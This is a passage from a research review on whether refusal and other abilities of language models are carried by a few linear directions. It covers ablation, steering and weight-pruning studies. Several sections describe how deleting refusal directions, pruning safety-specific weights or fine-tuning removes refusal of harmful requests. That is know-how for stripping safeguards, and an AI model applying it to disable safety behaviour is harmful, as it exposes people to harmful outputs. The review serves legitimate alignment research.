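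World knowledge was much harder to isolate. The edit lowered accuracy on it by 10.5 points and the average over 24 tasks by 4.3. These scores are not quite comparable, because world knowledge was scored by the model's preference between two options and the average by its written answers, but the edit clearly did more than remove facts. Removing language generation raised perplexity more than fourfold. Fu and colleagues expect such tasks to be harder to isolate because they rely on circuitry that many abilities share.

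The test sets also have only 20 to 40 questions each. The fall in language understanding from 100% to 96.7% is one question out of 30, and the fall in world knowledge is four out of 38.

The most dramatic result, a score of 0% on arithmetic, may not show a loss of ability. A model that had forgotten arithmetic would prefer the right answer about half the time. Never preferring it would be unlikely unless the model had some information about which answer was right. Fu and colleagues want the two answers to become equally likely, but their loss is a difference of log-probabilities, which keeps falling as the model comes to prefer the wrong answer. In one of their examples, a model that had preferred the right name by 31 percentage points ended up preferring the wrong one by 22. Training may therefore have taught some of the models to avoid correct answers, and those models might still be able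 to calculate.

Fu and colleagues also argue that capabilities occupy few dimensions because higher-rank corrections removed them less effectively. On translation, ranks 1 and 2 each lowered accuracy by 20 points, rank 4 by 13 and rank 8 by 15. But a rank-8 correction can do anything a rank-2 correction can, so its smaller effect must come from the training. The factor α/*r* is one likely reason. If α stayed at 16, this factor multiplies the correction by 16 at rank 1 but only by 2 at rank 8, so the same training would change the model less at rank 8. The result shows that rank 1 or 2 per matrix is enough for a large effect on some tasks, but not that the capability itself has one or two dimensions.

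SCALPEL reduced common-sense accuracy by between 10 and 38 points in all six model families tested, while the average score on other tasks barely changed. It also did better than eight methods that choose components and add noise to them. When the target was identifying who received an object in a sentence, one of those methods lowered accuracy by 18 points and raised perplexity from 11 to 210, while SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 43 points and left perplexity at 11.2. Training the same kind of edit on randomly chosen answers would be a useful further control, because it would show how much any edit of this size can change the scores.

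### Why the sizes are hard to compare

Deleting one direction, neuron, head or weight removes a different amount of a model in each case. Deleting a direction from the residual stream affects everything later layers would have read along it. A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream. In Qwen3, a single head can write along as many as 128 directions, so deleting eight heads may remove far more information than deleting 17 directions. A weight connects one input to one output, and its importance depends on its position in the model.

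Showing that a capability takes more to remove than refusal requires using the same kind of edit on both. Most of the selective results above come from editing neurons, attention heads or features, or from trained corrections, so they show that capabilities can be separable but not that one direction controls them. Only the grammar experiments used the kind of edit that removes refusal, and they needed several directions per layer. None of these studies removed a broad skill such as mathematics by deleting a single direction while sparing other skills, but most did not look for such a direction. Whether a lost skill returns after brief retraining is a separate question.

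The table lists the edits by what they delete. "Points" are percentage points.

| Study and target | Size of edit | Loss on target | Loss elsewhere | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Directions** | | | | |
| *LEACE*: part of speech, LLaMA 30B | About 17 per layer | 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte | Not separated from target | Equal number of random directions: no change |
| *LEACE*: part of speech, Pythia 12B | About 17 per layer | 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte | Not separated from target | Equal number of random directions: 0.63 |
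| Kumon and Yanaka: phrase boundaries in translation | All linear information, every layer | 91.4% to almost 0% | Content words: 87.9% to 83.8% | Erasing other kinds of syntax |
| **Features** | | | | |
| Deng and colleagues: China | One linked group | Beijing drops from 97% to outside the top five answers | Model still names capitals | Deleting the capital-city group has a different effect |
| **Neurons** | | | | |
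| Han and colleagues: language | 0.1% of MLP neurons | 20.4% | Under 0.5% | Neurons selected for other kinds of task |
| Han and colleagues: physical reasoning | 0.1% of MLP neurons | 16.0% | 4.1% | Neurons selected for other kinds of task |
| **Heads** | | | | |
| Chen and colleagues: logic, Qwen3-14B | 64 fact-retrieval heads | Preference for right answer falls by 0.74 | Not tested | 64 random heads: rises by 0.04 |
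| **Weights** | | | | |
| Yu and colleagues: no specific target | One weight | Coherent text lost | Accuracy on other tests falls to guessing | Thousands of other large weights: a few points |
| Fu and colleagues: translation | Rank 2 per matrix | 82.5% to 57.5% | Average over 24 tasks rises 1.6 points | No random edit |
| Fu and colleagues: world knowledge | Rank 2 per matrix | 76.3% to 65.8% | Average over 24 tasks falls 4.3 points | No random edit |
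| Fu and colleagues: language understanding | Rank 2 per matrix | 100% to 96.7% | Average over 24 tasks falls 2.0 points | No random edit |
| **Whole components** | | | | |
| Borobia and colleagues: attention, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6 of 24 layers | GSM8K: 35% to 0% | MMLU: 48.9% to 21.4% | Six random layers: same average accuracy |
| Borobia and colleagues: middle attention, Falcon-H1-0.5B | Attention in 12 of 36 blocks | GSM8K: 40% to 0% | MMLU: 56.8% to 44.1% | Last 12 blocks: GSM8K 26%, MMLU 55.3% |

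## Does a direction carry a reasoning skill, or only decide when the skill is used?

Even if small edits can damage capabilities, one can still argue that capabilities differ from safety behaviour. A direction might switch a disposition such as refusal on or off, while a skill consists of many computations that no single direction contains. If so, deleting the refusal direction would remove refusal itself, but deleting a direction connected with mathematics would at most stop the model from using a skill it still has.

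Reasoning is a good test of this idea because researchers have looked for directions behind both the habits and the accuracy of reasoning models. Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought, in which they try out and check ideas, before answering.

### Switches, ingredients and readouts

A direction can be related to a skill in several ways, which are easiest to see in a toy model. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its activation has one entry for each. A third entry, *s*, is a switch. The later layers compute

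output = *s* × *a* × *b* + (1 − *s*) × 10

so the model multiplies when *s* is 1 and always guesses 10 when *s* is 0. A fourth entry, *c*, is 1 when the model is about to be right, but no later layer uses it. The entries *a* and *b* are ingredients of the calculation, and *c* is only a readout. Starting with the switch on, setting one entry to zero has these effects:

| Entry set to zero | Output for 3 × 4 | Output for 5 × 6 |
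|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 30 |
| Switch *s* | 10 | 10 |
| Ingredient *a* | 0 | 0 |
| Readout *c* | 12 | 30 |

Deleting either the switch or an ingredient ruins the answers, so ablation alone can't distinguish them. Adding the same amount back on every problem does distinguish them. Adding 1 to the deleted switch corrects the answers to both 3 × 4 and 5 × 6. Adding 3 to the deleted ingredient corrects 3 × 4 but gives 18 instead of 30 for 5 × 6, and no other constant fixes both, because an ingredient needs a different value for each problem.

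A probe on *c* would predict perfectly whether the model is about to be right, but editing *c* would not change any answer. Steering usually adds the same vector whatever the input, so it can find directions that decide when a skill is used, but it will fail on directions that carry part of the skill and on those that only reflect its result.

### Trained vectors that improve mathematics

The best evidence that a direction can switch reasoning on comes from vectors trained to raise accuracy. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and used reinforcement learning to train only a vector added to its residual stream. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote 16 answers and an automatic checker marked them. Training raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for that problem and lowered that of the others.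 If 4 of the 16 were right, each right answer had a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one had a weight of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

Earlier 2025 work by the same group trained one such vector at every layer and matched the performance of fully fine-tuned models. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers and 3,584 dimensions, that means training about 100,000 numbers instead of more than seven billion weights. Each vector is the same for every problem and token, so it cannot hold the intermediate results of a particular problem. The ability to work them out must therefore already be in the original weights.

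The 2026 study trained a vector at one layer at a time to find out what each does. It tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench). Most single vectors raised average accuracy. None matched the full set of vectors when the models sampled each token according to its probability, but several did when the models always chose the most likely token. Part of the full set's advantage therefore seems to come from making the models' choices less random.

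The vector at Qwen's last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and the fully trained model. Since no later layer processes this vector, it acts almost like a fixed bonus or penalty for each token. It boosted the token "To" most, mainly as the first word of the answer.

Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt, so that the base model continued every answer from that word. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector and more than a third of the gain from full training. This is probably because solutions that begin with a phrase like "To find the area" usually go on to set out their steps, which the base model could already do.

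In Llama, the last-layer vector closed less of the gap and mainly made "Step" more likely. Adding "Step" to the prompt also improved the base model. When the model always chose the most likely token, adding the word worked better than using the vector, plausibly because the vector keeps acting after the first word and disturbs later steps.

Vectors at other layers do more than choose an opening word. The vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer raised accuracy further, to about 39% on average, and worked mainly through the final MLP. It made the model favour words such as "calculations" over "solution", as well as line breaks and the symbols that begin Python comments. The team suggests that the change of words may keep the model from finishing too early. The vector still changes how the model approaches a problem, while the calculations come from the original weights.

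The choice of direction matters. At two middle layers, the team trained a second vector perpendicular to the first, and it did not match the original at either layer. But no single reasoning direction runs through the whole model. A vector's effect drifts through later layers until it is nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained there. Refusal is simpler in this respect, because in many models ablating one direction at every layer removes most refusal behaviour.

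How well the vectors work also depends on the model they act on. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the chat version 74% of the gain that its own vectors gave. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, however, vectors from the mathematics version lowered the chat version's performance by about a third of the amount that its own vectors raised it.

These results show that adding a vector can elicit a skill the model was underusing, but not that the skill depends on the vector's direction. Testing that would require removing the direction and checking whether the model loses the skill. A model that no longer tends to begin with "To" could still solve the problems if a user typed the word. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments on refusal, adding a direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing most harmful ones.

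### Backtracking and uncertainty

Other directions control particular habits of reasoning. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to reason like its R1 model. They used GPT-4o to label sentences in 500 of the models' chains of thought. The labels included expressing uncertainty, testing an idea on an example, and backtracking (abandoning an approach and trying another).

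For each habit, they computed a vector by subtracting the average activation over all the text from the average in and just before the labelled sentences. They then steered three models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 50 new tasks. Adding a habit's vector made the habit more common, and subtracting it made the habit less common. The experiment measured how often each habit occurred, so it shows that the vectors control a disposition but does not show that they improve reasoning.

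In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated where the backtracking direction comes from. They ran the same chains of thought through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, and Llama-3.1-8B, the base model DeepSeek made it from. In each model, they computed a direction as a difference in means, using tokens about 8 to 13 places before backtracking. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

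The direction from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as effectively as the reasoning model's own direction did, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. So the base model already has the direction but lacks whatever connects it to backtracking, which training on reasoning supplied. Steering along the same direction can therefore affect two closely related models very differently, depending on what their later layers do with it.

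The direction doesn't directly raise the scores of words such as "wait", so it is more than a bonus for those words. It also worked much better than several comparison vectors, including the average activation and the directions for deduction and for setting up a problem. But random noise also increased the use of "Wait" somewhat, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model.

The direction Ward and colleagues found is not the only trigger for backtracking. It was active in much of the text, including places where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. They suspect that several directions work together. Their evidence comes from one reasoning model, and they mostly measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm".

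### How long to reason

A model must also adjust how much it reasons to suit the problem. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* that a linear probe could predict the length of a chain of thought before the model wrote any of it. In one model, the correlation between predicted and actual lengths was 0.84.

To find a direction, researchers subtracted the average activation on the easiest of five levels of mathematics problems from the average on each harder level. The four resulting vectors pointed almost the same way, with cosine similarities of about 0.99, and were longer for harder levels. Subtracting a multiple of the average of these vectors shortened the chain of thought and generally lowered accuracy, but didn't change the length of the final answer. This average vector works partly by changing the probability of the marker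 that ends the chain of thought.

Adding the vector raised average accuracy across three mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points in five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The largest gain on a single test was from 61.3% to 67.1% on AIME 2024, equivalent to less than two of its 30 problems. Stronger steering brought no further gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. This is what one would expect if the direction only controls when the skill is used, because more time lets a model use the skill it already has but doesn't improve that skill.

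### Whether to use a tool

The evidence on tool use is less clear. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) let five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters run code, search the web or ask the user a question. Each step of a response began with a heading that named the type of step. The team subtracted the average activation at the headings for a tool from the average at the headings for plain reasoning.

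Adding this vector should make the model reason instead of calling the tool, and ablating its direction should do the opposite. Some of the results, in calls per question and percentage accuracy, were:

| Model and task | Calls: no edit | Added | Ablated | Accuracy: no edit | Added | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.93 | 0.35 | 2.25 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 48.8 |
| Mistral-Small, mathematics | 1.55 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 76.0 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
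| Llama-3.1-8B, current facts | 2.05 | 1.50 | 3.87 | 56.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo, current facts | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.87 | 59.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 |

On mathematics problems, adding the vector nearly eliminated tool calls in some models. Llama's accuracy fell by only 2.7 points, so it could do most of the work without running code. Mistral-Small's accuracy fell by 10.6 points, which is harder to call a small loss.

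Missing searches cannot fully explain the larger losses on questions about current facts, although Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to them. Mistral-Nemo lost 12 points even though it searched as often as before. In all five models, accuracy on these questions also fell by similar amounts whether the team added the vector (10 to 14 points) or ablated its direction (9 to 15 points), although ablation made every model search more.

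The team explains the losses under ablation by saying that the unedited models already strike a balance between searching and answering directly. Alternatively, both edits may damage something the models need in order to answer, whether or not they search. A random edit of equal size at the same headings would help separate these explanations. The direction influences whether a model calls a tool, but editing it also affects other parts of the task.

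### Reading correctness without controlling it

If a constant vector could carry a skill, the most useful one would make reasoning correct. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched for such a vector in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on ChainSearch, a version of the number puzzle from the television programme *Countdown*. The model gets six numbers and must combine them to reach a target, using each at most once. It writes out every step and can go back if it reaches a dead end.

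As a simpler example, suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 10, and the target is 32. Multiplying 3 by 10 leaves 2 and 30, which add up to 32. Multiplying 2 by 3 leaves 6 and 10, which can't make 32, so the model has to go back. Because the model is small and the rules are exact, the team could test every layer and attention head at many points in a solution.

Early in the solution, linear probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be right, and by the end their AUROC was about 0.94. By then the model has written nearly all of its solution, so the probes may be picking up the result of the search rather than anything that guides it.

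The team also trained probes to detect dead ends, but one of the paper's examples of a dead end is wrong. It describes the target 425 as unreachable from 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, but 450 − (50 ÷ 10 × 3 + 10) = 425. Any similar errors in the automatic labels would affect the results on dead ends, but not those on final answers.

Nwadike and colleagues steered with three kinds of vector: probe directions, differences in means, and vectors optimised to make a correct final answer more likely. They compared each setting with no steering on the same 256 problems. When they steered attention heads, the most wrong answers any setting corrected was five. The difference in means and the optimised vector both achieved this, but the first also made four right answers wrong and the second made three wrong. Even the second result could easily be luck, because if each of the eight changed answers were equally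 likely to improve or worsen, at least five would improve 36% of the time. Steering all 22 attention heads along probe directions corrected three answers and made seven wrong.

Steering other parts of the model did no better, and steering more often mainly spoiled more answers. The edits were strong enough to change how much the model wrote and how often it backtracked, but they didn't make its search more accurate.

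This is good evidence that a correctness direction can be a readout, but weaker evidence against vectors like those that improved Qwen's mathematics. The ChainSearch model trained on millions of examples of this one puzzle, so it may have had little unused ability for a vector to elicit. The vectors in ChainSearch were also optimised for the final answer, whereas reinforcement learning rewarded Qwen for whole solutions that ended correctly. Studies that Nwadike and colleagues cite improved accuracy by steering habits such as reflection and switching between approaches.

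### Errors that a model can usually avoid

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which a larger model does have unused ability. Llama-3.1-8B answered each medical exam question ten times. Liu calls a wrong answer "overthinking" if its chain of thought was longer than 200 tokens and the model got the same question right in at least 60% of its attempts. More than 99% of wrong answers had a chain of thought that long, so the label mostly identifies mistakes on questions the model usually gets right.

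A probe distinguished these mistakes from other mistakes with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model away from these mistakes on 1,273 new questions, but none reliably improved accuracy. Steering towards correct answers in general lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The steering method itself worked, since the same code controlled refusal and steering changed between 38% and 56% of the medical answers in the conditions Liu checked.

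The same model could give better answers, since taking the majority vote of ten attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points. A small trained network that varied its correction with the activation raised accuracy by 2.8 points. If that modest gain holds up, it suggests that the model needed different corrections on different questions, as with the toy model's missing ingredient. But Liu's constant vectors came from probes and averages, and a vector trained by reinforcement learning might have done better.

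Liu also ablated the overthinking direction, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The edit corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct ones wrong. Ablating ten random directions, one at a time, raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. Accuracy should have risen if the overthinking direction carried only errors, so it seems to carry something the model uses to answer correctly. The effect is small, though, and a version of the edit that adjusted for the spread of the examples lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, which could be due to chance.

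### A difficulty direction that did not explain the effect

Probes can also read difficulty from reasoning models. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, treated the activations during a chain of thought as points along a path. They calculated the path's directness by dividing the distance between its ends by its total length. A path that covers 10 units and ends 2 units from its start has a directness of 0.2.

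Longer paths tend to be less direct, and harder problems produce longer chains of thought, so the team corrected for length. After this correction, reasoning models took more direct paths on harder programming problems, with a median correlation of 0.41. For comparable chat models, the correlation was about zero. Linear probes could predict difficulty from the same activations, so the difficulty direction might produce this pattern.

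The team tested that idea in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by using INLP to remove linear information about difficulty. This reduced the share of variance a probe could explain from 0.215 to 0.012, but the correlation between difficulty and directness barely changed, from 0.4829 to 0.4828. However, they edited recorded activations after the model had finished writing, so the edit could not affect later computation. Removing a few of 3,584 dimensions from a recorded path would rarely change its overall shape.

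Steering the model while it reasoned was a better causal test. The team shifted the activations along the difficulty direction by up to three standard deviations either way. The correlation varied without a consistent trend, as it did when they steered along a random or a perpendicular direction, and chain-of-thought length stayed within 5% of normal. The difficulty direction therefore did not mediate the pattern it seemed to predict. These tests measured the path and length of the reasoning, so they don't show whether the direction affects accuracy.

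The result on length seems to contradict Sheng and colleagues, who changed the length of reasoning in the same model with a difficulty vector, but the two studies computed their directions differently. Sheng and colleagues averaged activations from immediately before reasoning began, so their vector could encode how much the model was going to write. Gjølbye and colleagues removed differences in length from both the activations and the difficulty scores before training their probe, so their direction is unlikely to control length.

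Two other studies from 2026 also found readable directions that did not control reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examined whether models rely on their written reasoning. On easy questions, models often reached the right answer even after their reasoning had been tampered with, but on hard ones they followed the altered reasoning and made errors. Probes could detect where a question fell between these two cases, but adding vectors along one or several of the probe directions did not reliably change how much the models relied on the reasoning.

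*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) gives a simpler explanation for some of these failures. Directions that seemed to separate modes of reasoning mostly tracked the format of the task. Steering along them affected the models about as much as adding a random vector of the same size.

### Selecting a skill and performing it

Selecting a skill does differ from performing it. An opening word recovered much of Qwen's improvement because the model could already do the mathematics, and the backtracking direction worked only in a model that had learned to respond to it.

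But this distinction doesn't separate safety from capabilities. Backtracking, reasoning for longer and calling a tool are dispositions, even though they can raise scores on capability tests. Directions control them in much the same way as they control refusal or the character traits that persona vectors adjust. Safety also requires skill. A constant vector can make a model refuse everything, but to refuse only harmful requests, the model has to compute whether each request is harmful.

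Comparing the refusal direction with mathematical ability as a whole is therefore unfair, because refusing is more like deciding to write out a solution. Solving the problem is more like recognising that a request is harmful.

At least some skills depend on a few directions, contrary to the stronger claim that skills are too spread out to do so. Erasing part-of-speech information removed only about 17 directions per layer but ruined word prediction. Those directions seem to carry information the skill uses, because their values have to change from word to word. They don't contain the whole skill of writing grammatical sentences, but it fails without them, just as the toy model cannot multiply once *a* is removed.

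Failed attempts to steer correctness don't support the claim. In the toy model, adding a constant to *a* never improves multiplication in general, but deleting *a* destroys the ability. Similarly, the steering failures in ChainSearch and the medical questions show only that constant vectors did not supply the skill. A small subspace may still carry something the skill needs. Testing that requires ablating the subspace, or swapping its values between problems to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

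Refusal may still be easier to separate from other computation than reasoning errors are. Liu found that the refusal direction had almost no overlap with the directions for medical mistakes, while about 88% of each mistake direction lay along a shared difference between right and wrong answers. Some of that shared part is expected, because every mistake direction is computed by comparing right answers with wrong ones. It was still 63% when Liu shuffled the labels for the types of mistake. Comparing refusal with one group of errors is also too narrow a test to establish a general difference between safety and capabilities.

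Ablation and addition are most informative about a skill when used together. A researcher could delete a direction until the model fails, then try to restore the skill with one fixed vector or opening phrase, testing it on problems that weren't used to choose it. If the skill returned, the deletion had mainly removed a way of selecting the skill. If the skill returned only with values specific to each problem, the deletion had removed part of the skill itself. The model that SCALPEL reduced to 0% on arithmetic would be a good first test, since it may still be able to calculate.

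## Is safety behaviour itself as low-dimensional and separable as the argument assumes?

The argument that safety is shallow assumes that a few linear directions mediate safety behaviour. Arditi and colleagues' evidence for this comes from plainly harmful requests. But chat models also decline requests for other reasons, such as when a question is too vague to answer or treats the model as a person with a body, and safety involves more than declining requests. The assumption could therefore hold for refusals of harmful requests but not for safety behaviour in general.

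### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals into 11 categories. Six concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crime, and professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give. Two concern things a model can't do, two concern requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and one covers harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each category in each of three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

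In Gemma 2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the directions for vague or impossible requests. Cosines can make directions look more different than they are, as Ying and colleagues found for truth directions, so steering results matter more.

The team steered each model on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They chose the prompts so that the unedited model refused exactly half of each group. Some of the refusal rates after steering, in per cent, were:

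| Direction added | Gemma: harmful | Gemma: harmless | Llama: harmful | Llama: harmless | Qwen: harmful | Qwen: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| General safety | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 94 | 97 |
| Hate speech | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Treating the model as a person | 100 | 97 | 88 | 85 | 96 | 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 | 94 | 65 | 70 | 50 | 47 |

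Steering made the models refuse more requests of every kind, and they became no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

When nearly every rate is close to 100%, it is hard to tell how the directions differ. But Joad and colleagues also steered at weaker settings, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests still rose together. The directions for categories unrelated to safety reached their maximum effect a little more gradually.

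The wording did differ. Steering along the direction for personal questions made models stress that they aren't human, while the direction for incomplete requests made them briefly express confusion. The safety directions made them talk about harm and illegality.

Ablation showed larger differences between the categories. With the safety direction deleted, the models stopped refusing most safety-related requests but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. A second ablation test is hard to reconcile with this one. On one pool of prompts that the models normally refused, deleting the general safety direction changed only 2% to 14% of the refusals, while deleting a direction computed from all 11 categories changed 70% to 87%. Both tests suggest that the kinds of refusal share a component but also have their own. After the second test, it is unclear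 how much the general safety direction controls even safety refusals.

Sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many features, gave similar results for Gemma and Llama. A small set of features was active across the categories, and a larger set was active in only one or a few of them. Rebuilding each category's direction from its top-ranked features gave a close match to the original, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.85 and 0.97. The analysis covers only the token just before the reply, so it would miss features that matter only while the model is processing the request.

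### How one direction can control a decision with many inputs

A toy example shows why directions that differ this much can have the same effect. Suppose an activation has two entries, one for signs of violence and one for signs of fraud, and the model refuses when their sum is above 3. A harmful request at (2, 2) has a sum of 4, so the model refuses it. Setting either entry to 0 reduces the sum to 2, and the model complies. A harmless request at (1, 1) has a sum of 2, and adding 2 to either entry raises the sum to 4 and makes the model refuse.

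Two perpendicular directions therefore both pass the test for mediation, and so does every direction between them. For example, deleting the direction halfway between them turns (2, 2) into (0, 0). But the decision depends on only one number, the sum of the two coordinates, so moving along (1, −1) has no effect on refusal because it leaves the sum unchanged.

The 11 directions probably work in a similar way. Suppose each is the sum of a part they all share and a part of its own, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. A cosine of 0.5 between any two directions then means that the shared part is √0.5, or about 71%, of each direction's length. A push along any of them is therefore also a push about 71% as large along the shared part, even though the directions look quite different.

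### Cones of refusal directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports cones of directions that control refusal in chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. A cone is a region like the one in the toy model, containing every direction that mixes a set of perpendicular directions in positive amounts. All the models tested had such cones, with up to five dimensions.

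As the team added dimensions to the cones, more of the directions they sampled gave poor control, especially in small models. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 supported larger cones than the 1.5-billion-parameter version, perhaps because its activations have 5,120 entries instead of 1,536, which leaves more room for separate directions.

A cone alone doesn't prove that refusal has several mechanisms, since the toy model has a cone but makes only one decision. Wollschläger and colleagues found a related problem in real models, where later layers linked two perpendicular refusal directions. When they deleted either direction, those layers expressed the other less strongly.

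They therefore defined a stricter kind of independence. Two directions *a* and *b* are independent if, at every layer,

cos(*x*, *b*) = cos(*x* with *a* ablated throughout, *b*)

and the same holds with *a* and *b* exchanged. Here *x* is the activation at that layer. The team found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this condition. Each further direction they found had less effect than the earlier ones, but still clearly more than a random direction. In Gemma 2-2B, deleting several independent directions removed more refusals than deleting one. Deleting several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

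This is good evidence that refusal has several partly separate inputs, but weaker evidence that it involves several separate decisions, because independent inputs can still be added together to produce one decision. The search may also have found directions that the models rarely use. However, the team found text inputs that strongly suppressed one of the independent directions, so ordinary text processing can affect it. They add that they optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding mechanisms that differ more.

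### Judging harm and refusing

A refusal direction might represent that a request is harmful, or only that the model is about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. It compared activations at the end of the user's request with those at the end of the chat template, the fixed text between the request and the reply. Most earlier work, including the 2024 refusal study, focused on the template.

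The models' mistakes are the informative cases, because in them a request's harmfulness doesn't match whether the model refuses it. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but those for accepted requests at the end of the template. When it refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for harmless requests at the end of the request, but those for refused requests at the end of the template. In Llama 2, this second pattern appeared only in later layers.

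The separation is less complete than these averages suggest. Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests that each model had accepted and classified them using the activations at the end of the request. This method labelled 94% of them harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2, where random guessing would give 50%. So the two newer models may have accepted many of these requests because they did not represent them as harmful.

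The team computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but in the other two models the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction.

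To tell the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the team followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". "No" usually goes with refusing, but here it meant that the request was harmless. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as it should if the direction represents harm. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

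This is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The evidence about the refusal direction is harder to interpret. If that direction made both a request seem more harmful and the word "No" more likely, the two effects would counteract each other. The result shows that the effect on wording was larger, but the direction might still have a smaller effect on judgement.

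Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model began to accept new harmful requests, but its activations at the end of those requests still represented them as harmful almost as strongly as before. The refusal representation also changed little. This suggests that the model's behaviour can change while both representations stay roughly the same, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning removes the refusal representation and spares the judgement of harm.

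These results explain how one direction can mediate refusal without storing everything refusal depends on. The refusal direction holds one number per token at each layer, and the model needs many other computations to set that number correctly and write a suitable reply. Deleting the direction blocks a route from the judgement to the reply. The harmfulness directions also varied more with the type of risk than the refusal directions did, as one would expect if many different judgements lead to a more uniform response.

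### Safety regions in the weights

A few linear directions can control a decision even when the weights that produce it are spread widely or shared with other abilities. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights fit this description. In a separate analysis of directions in the weight matrices, they estimated that about 2.5% of the total rank was specific to safety.

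Removing either set raised the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse from zero to over 90% and only slightly reduced average accuracy on six standard tests. Any response without a typical refusal phrase counted as a failure to refuse, so some of those responses may have been useless rather than harmful.

A sparse set of weights or directions can still be large. In the smaller model, 3% is about 200 million weights, and 2.5% of the rank of a matrix with 4,096 dimensions is about 100 directions. Han and colleagues lowered accuracy on formal reasoning by about a third by editing 0.1% of MLP neurons. Weights and neurons aren't equivalent units, and the edits didn't have equal effects, but these figures aren't evidence that safety occupies an unusually small part of a model.

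The selection of weights also helps explain why removing them does little damage to other abilities. Wei and colleagues point out that to decline a request for help with fraud, a model must understand the request, recognise the illegal intent and write a suitable answer. Much of this relies on general abilities, and the researchers deliberately excluded the weights that serve those abilities. They were looking for the part of refusal that a model can lose without much damage elsewhere, so the small size of that part is weak evidence of how much of the model is involved in refusal.

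They also found that freezing the safety-specific weights protected the models only against minor fine-tuning. More fine-tuning still undid refusal, perhaps by creating new routes around the frozen weights.

### When safety and usefulness share directions

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion after studying five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They started from the change in weights that turns a base model into an aligned one. If safety has its own subspace, the main directions of this change are a natural place to look for it.

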